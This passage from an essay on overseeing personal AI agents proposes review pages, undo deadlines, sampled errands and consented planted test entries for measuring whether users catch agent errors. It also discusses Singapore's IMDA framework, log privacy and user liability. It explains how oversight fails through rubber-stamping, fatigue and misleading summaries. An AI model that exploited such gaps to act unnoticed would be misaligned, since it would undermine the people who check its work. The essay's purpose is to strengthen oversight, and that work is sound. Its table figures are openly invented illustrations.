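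The user could still return the ink when they opened the page, but a weekly review would be too late for many purchases. The software should compare the deadline for undoing each action with the date of the next review. If the deadline comes first and the possible loss is more than the user wants to risk, the agent should ask before it acts. The Lisbon booking would have triggered an alert under this rule, because nobody could have reversed it a week later.

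The random errand is meant to reveal faults that the user's rules don't cover, but one errand a week is a small sample. If the agent mishandles one errand in 20 in the same way, the user has a 74% chance of seeing at least one faulty errand in half a year (1 − 0.95²⁶). If the user notices only half of the faulty errands they see, the chance of noticing at least one is 48%. The sample is much more useful to the provider. If 10,000 users each checked one errand, they would see about 500 faulty ones in the first week, and the provider could learn of the fault from their corrections without reading anyone's email.

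The design has a gap because it doesn't list the 22 routine emails individually. If the agent accepts the wrong meeting date in a reply to a colleague, the user will find out only through the automated reviewer, the random errand or the colleague. Listing each email would add almost two minutes of reading, and most of the lines would be dull.

### How a provider could show that people notice errors

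Providers can easily count how many users open the page, but neither that count nor the presence of an approval button shows that users check it well. Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish perceived, behavioural and effective oversight. People can feel vigilant, and click and scroll as a vigilant person would, without looking at the part that is wrong. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring how well people detect errors, intervene and recover, and how much time and mental effort this takes.

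Harmless planted entries can measure several of these at once. The provider might add a line about a draft email to the wrong person, for example, which the software would never send. Suppose it does this for 1,000 users:

| Stage | Users | Share of all users |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the page before the undo period ended | 400 | 40% |
| Noticed the planted entry | 240 | 24% |
| Chose the right correction | 216 | 22% |

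With these invented figures, the provider could truthfully advertise that 60% of readers notice errors, or that 90% of those who notice one correct it properly, even though 78% of the errors would remain. The most useful figure to publish is the share of all errors that users properly corrected, 22%, which a test of this size would estimate to within about 2.5 percentage points.

Time to notice should be reported with the same care. If the 240 users who noticed the entry took a median of six hours, that median leaves out the 760 who never noticed it. The share of all users who noticed before the undo period ended would be a better figure to publish.

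Providers should also count the real actions that users reverse. That count could be low because the agent is good or because nobody is checking, and the planted entries help distinguish the two.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers may also be losing attention if they approve just as much in less time, spend no longer on complicated work, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These signs can be tracked without planting errors, but they are indirect, because an experienced user may simply have become faster.

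A provider could also show how little of its agent's work needs checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's. For a user with five minutes a week for checking, the amount of review required could matter more than the difference in accuracy.

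### Rules that ask for proof

Singapore's framework comes close to recommending such evidence. The first version, published in January 2026, recommended regular audits of whether human oversight was effective but did not specify what to measure. After comments from more than 60 companies, IMDA added two indicators in May: how often people reject or change an agent's actions (the override rate) and how long they take to respond. The framework also suggests using data analysis to find reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's.

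IMDA says that a low override rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping and a short response time a sign of bias or fatigue. Both can also have innocent explanations, as the 97% approval rate for Claude Code showed. IMDA's list does not include planted errors, which would help to show which explanation is right. The framework is written for organisations that deploy agents, so it offers little to someone who wants to know whether a shopping agent's review page works.

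The framework is also not binding. In May, the member of parliament Sylvia Lim asked what would lead the government to turn it into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. In a written answer, the ministry for digital development (MDDI, 2026) described the framework as guidance and promised to keep monitoring and adjusting it, but did not say what would lead to enforceable standards.

The EU's AI Act sets no minimum detection rate for the people who oversee high-risk systems. European aviation rules, by contrast, require extra training for airport screeners who find too few fictitious weapons. A similar rule for agents could require the provider to improve the log page when too few users notice planted errors. It should not require users to take more training, because they don't work for the provider.

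### Objections to the design

Planted entries could annoy people, and a false line in a personal record is a form of deception. The provider should ask for consent, plant entries rarely and reveal each one as soon as the user reports it or finishes the review. Prompt disclosure also makes users less likely to dismiss a real but strange payment as another test. The false line should appear only on the review page and not in the audit trail, because invented events would make the trail poor evidence. Testing a page takes only 1,000 volunteers, so most users would never have to see a planted entry. Volunteers are probably more careful than other users, so their detection rate would overstate how often other users notice false entries.

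Testing can distort behaviour too. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and subject to Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to target it. An employer could use the results to discipline staff, and a provider could raise its open rate by pestering users with notifications. Publishing only group results would reduce the risk to staff, and having an outside auditor design the planted entries would make the results harder to manipulate.

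A summary could well make people overconfident, as the last display in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* did. One participant said of its ticks that "it just seems like it's 100% confident". The proposed page therefore has no ticks for claims that rest only on the agent's word, and it makes clear that most actions are not shown. It is unknown whether this would be enough. The provider could find out by asking people how sure they are after a review that contained a planted error. If those who missed the error are as confident as those who caught it, the page is still making people overconfident.

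Detailed logs also threaten privacy. A record of everything an email agent reads could reveal the user's health, debts and relationships, and it would include messages from people who never agreed to have them logged. Data protection regulators in France, Britain and Spain have published commentary on agents, according to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*.

Part of the answer is to record an agent's actions without copying the data it handles. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Salaries and bank details stay in a secure part of the hardware, and the agent receives only reference codes. A tamper-proof record still shows each step, including any that the system blocked. A personal agent's log could likewise record, without storing the text, that the agent opened message 4,812 at 10:14.

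This doesn't work for everything, because nobody could find the Saver rate in a log that left out the booking terms. A reasonable compromise would be to keep purchase details until the deadline for returns and disputes has passed, and to keep only the bare record for routine email. The automated reviewer would still have to read the messages, so the provider should not keep the reviewer's working notes longer than the log. These retention rules are a proposal, and the Terminal 3 case describes a working system but doesn't test its privacy.

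Finally, a review page could become a way to blame the user. A provider could answer any complaint by pointing out that the purchase was on the page. Passi and Singh use the term "moral crumple zones" for people who are blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. Current terms of service already make customers responsible for an agent's output, and the IMDA framework suggests that organisations might ask users to double-check all the information an agent provides, which nobody could do for 300 actions in five minutes.

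The contract should therefore state that showing an item on the page does not make the user liable for it. Passi and Singh want organisations that adopt agents to insist on access to the relevant logs after a failure, and on the right to an independent assessment. A private user cannot negotiate such terms, so consumer law would have to supply them. Published detection rates would also help, because a provider whose own tests show that only 24% of users notice an error on its page would struggle to argue that any reasonable user would have seen it.
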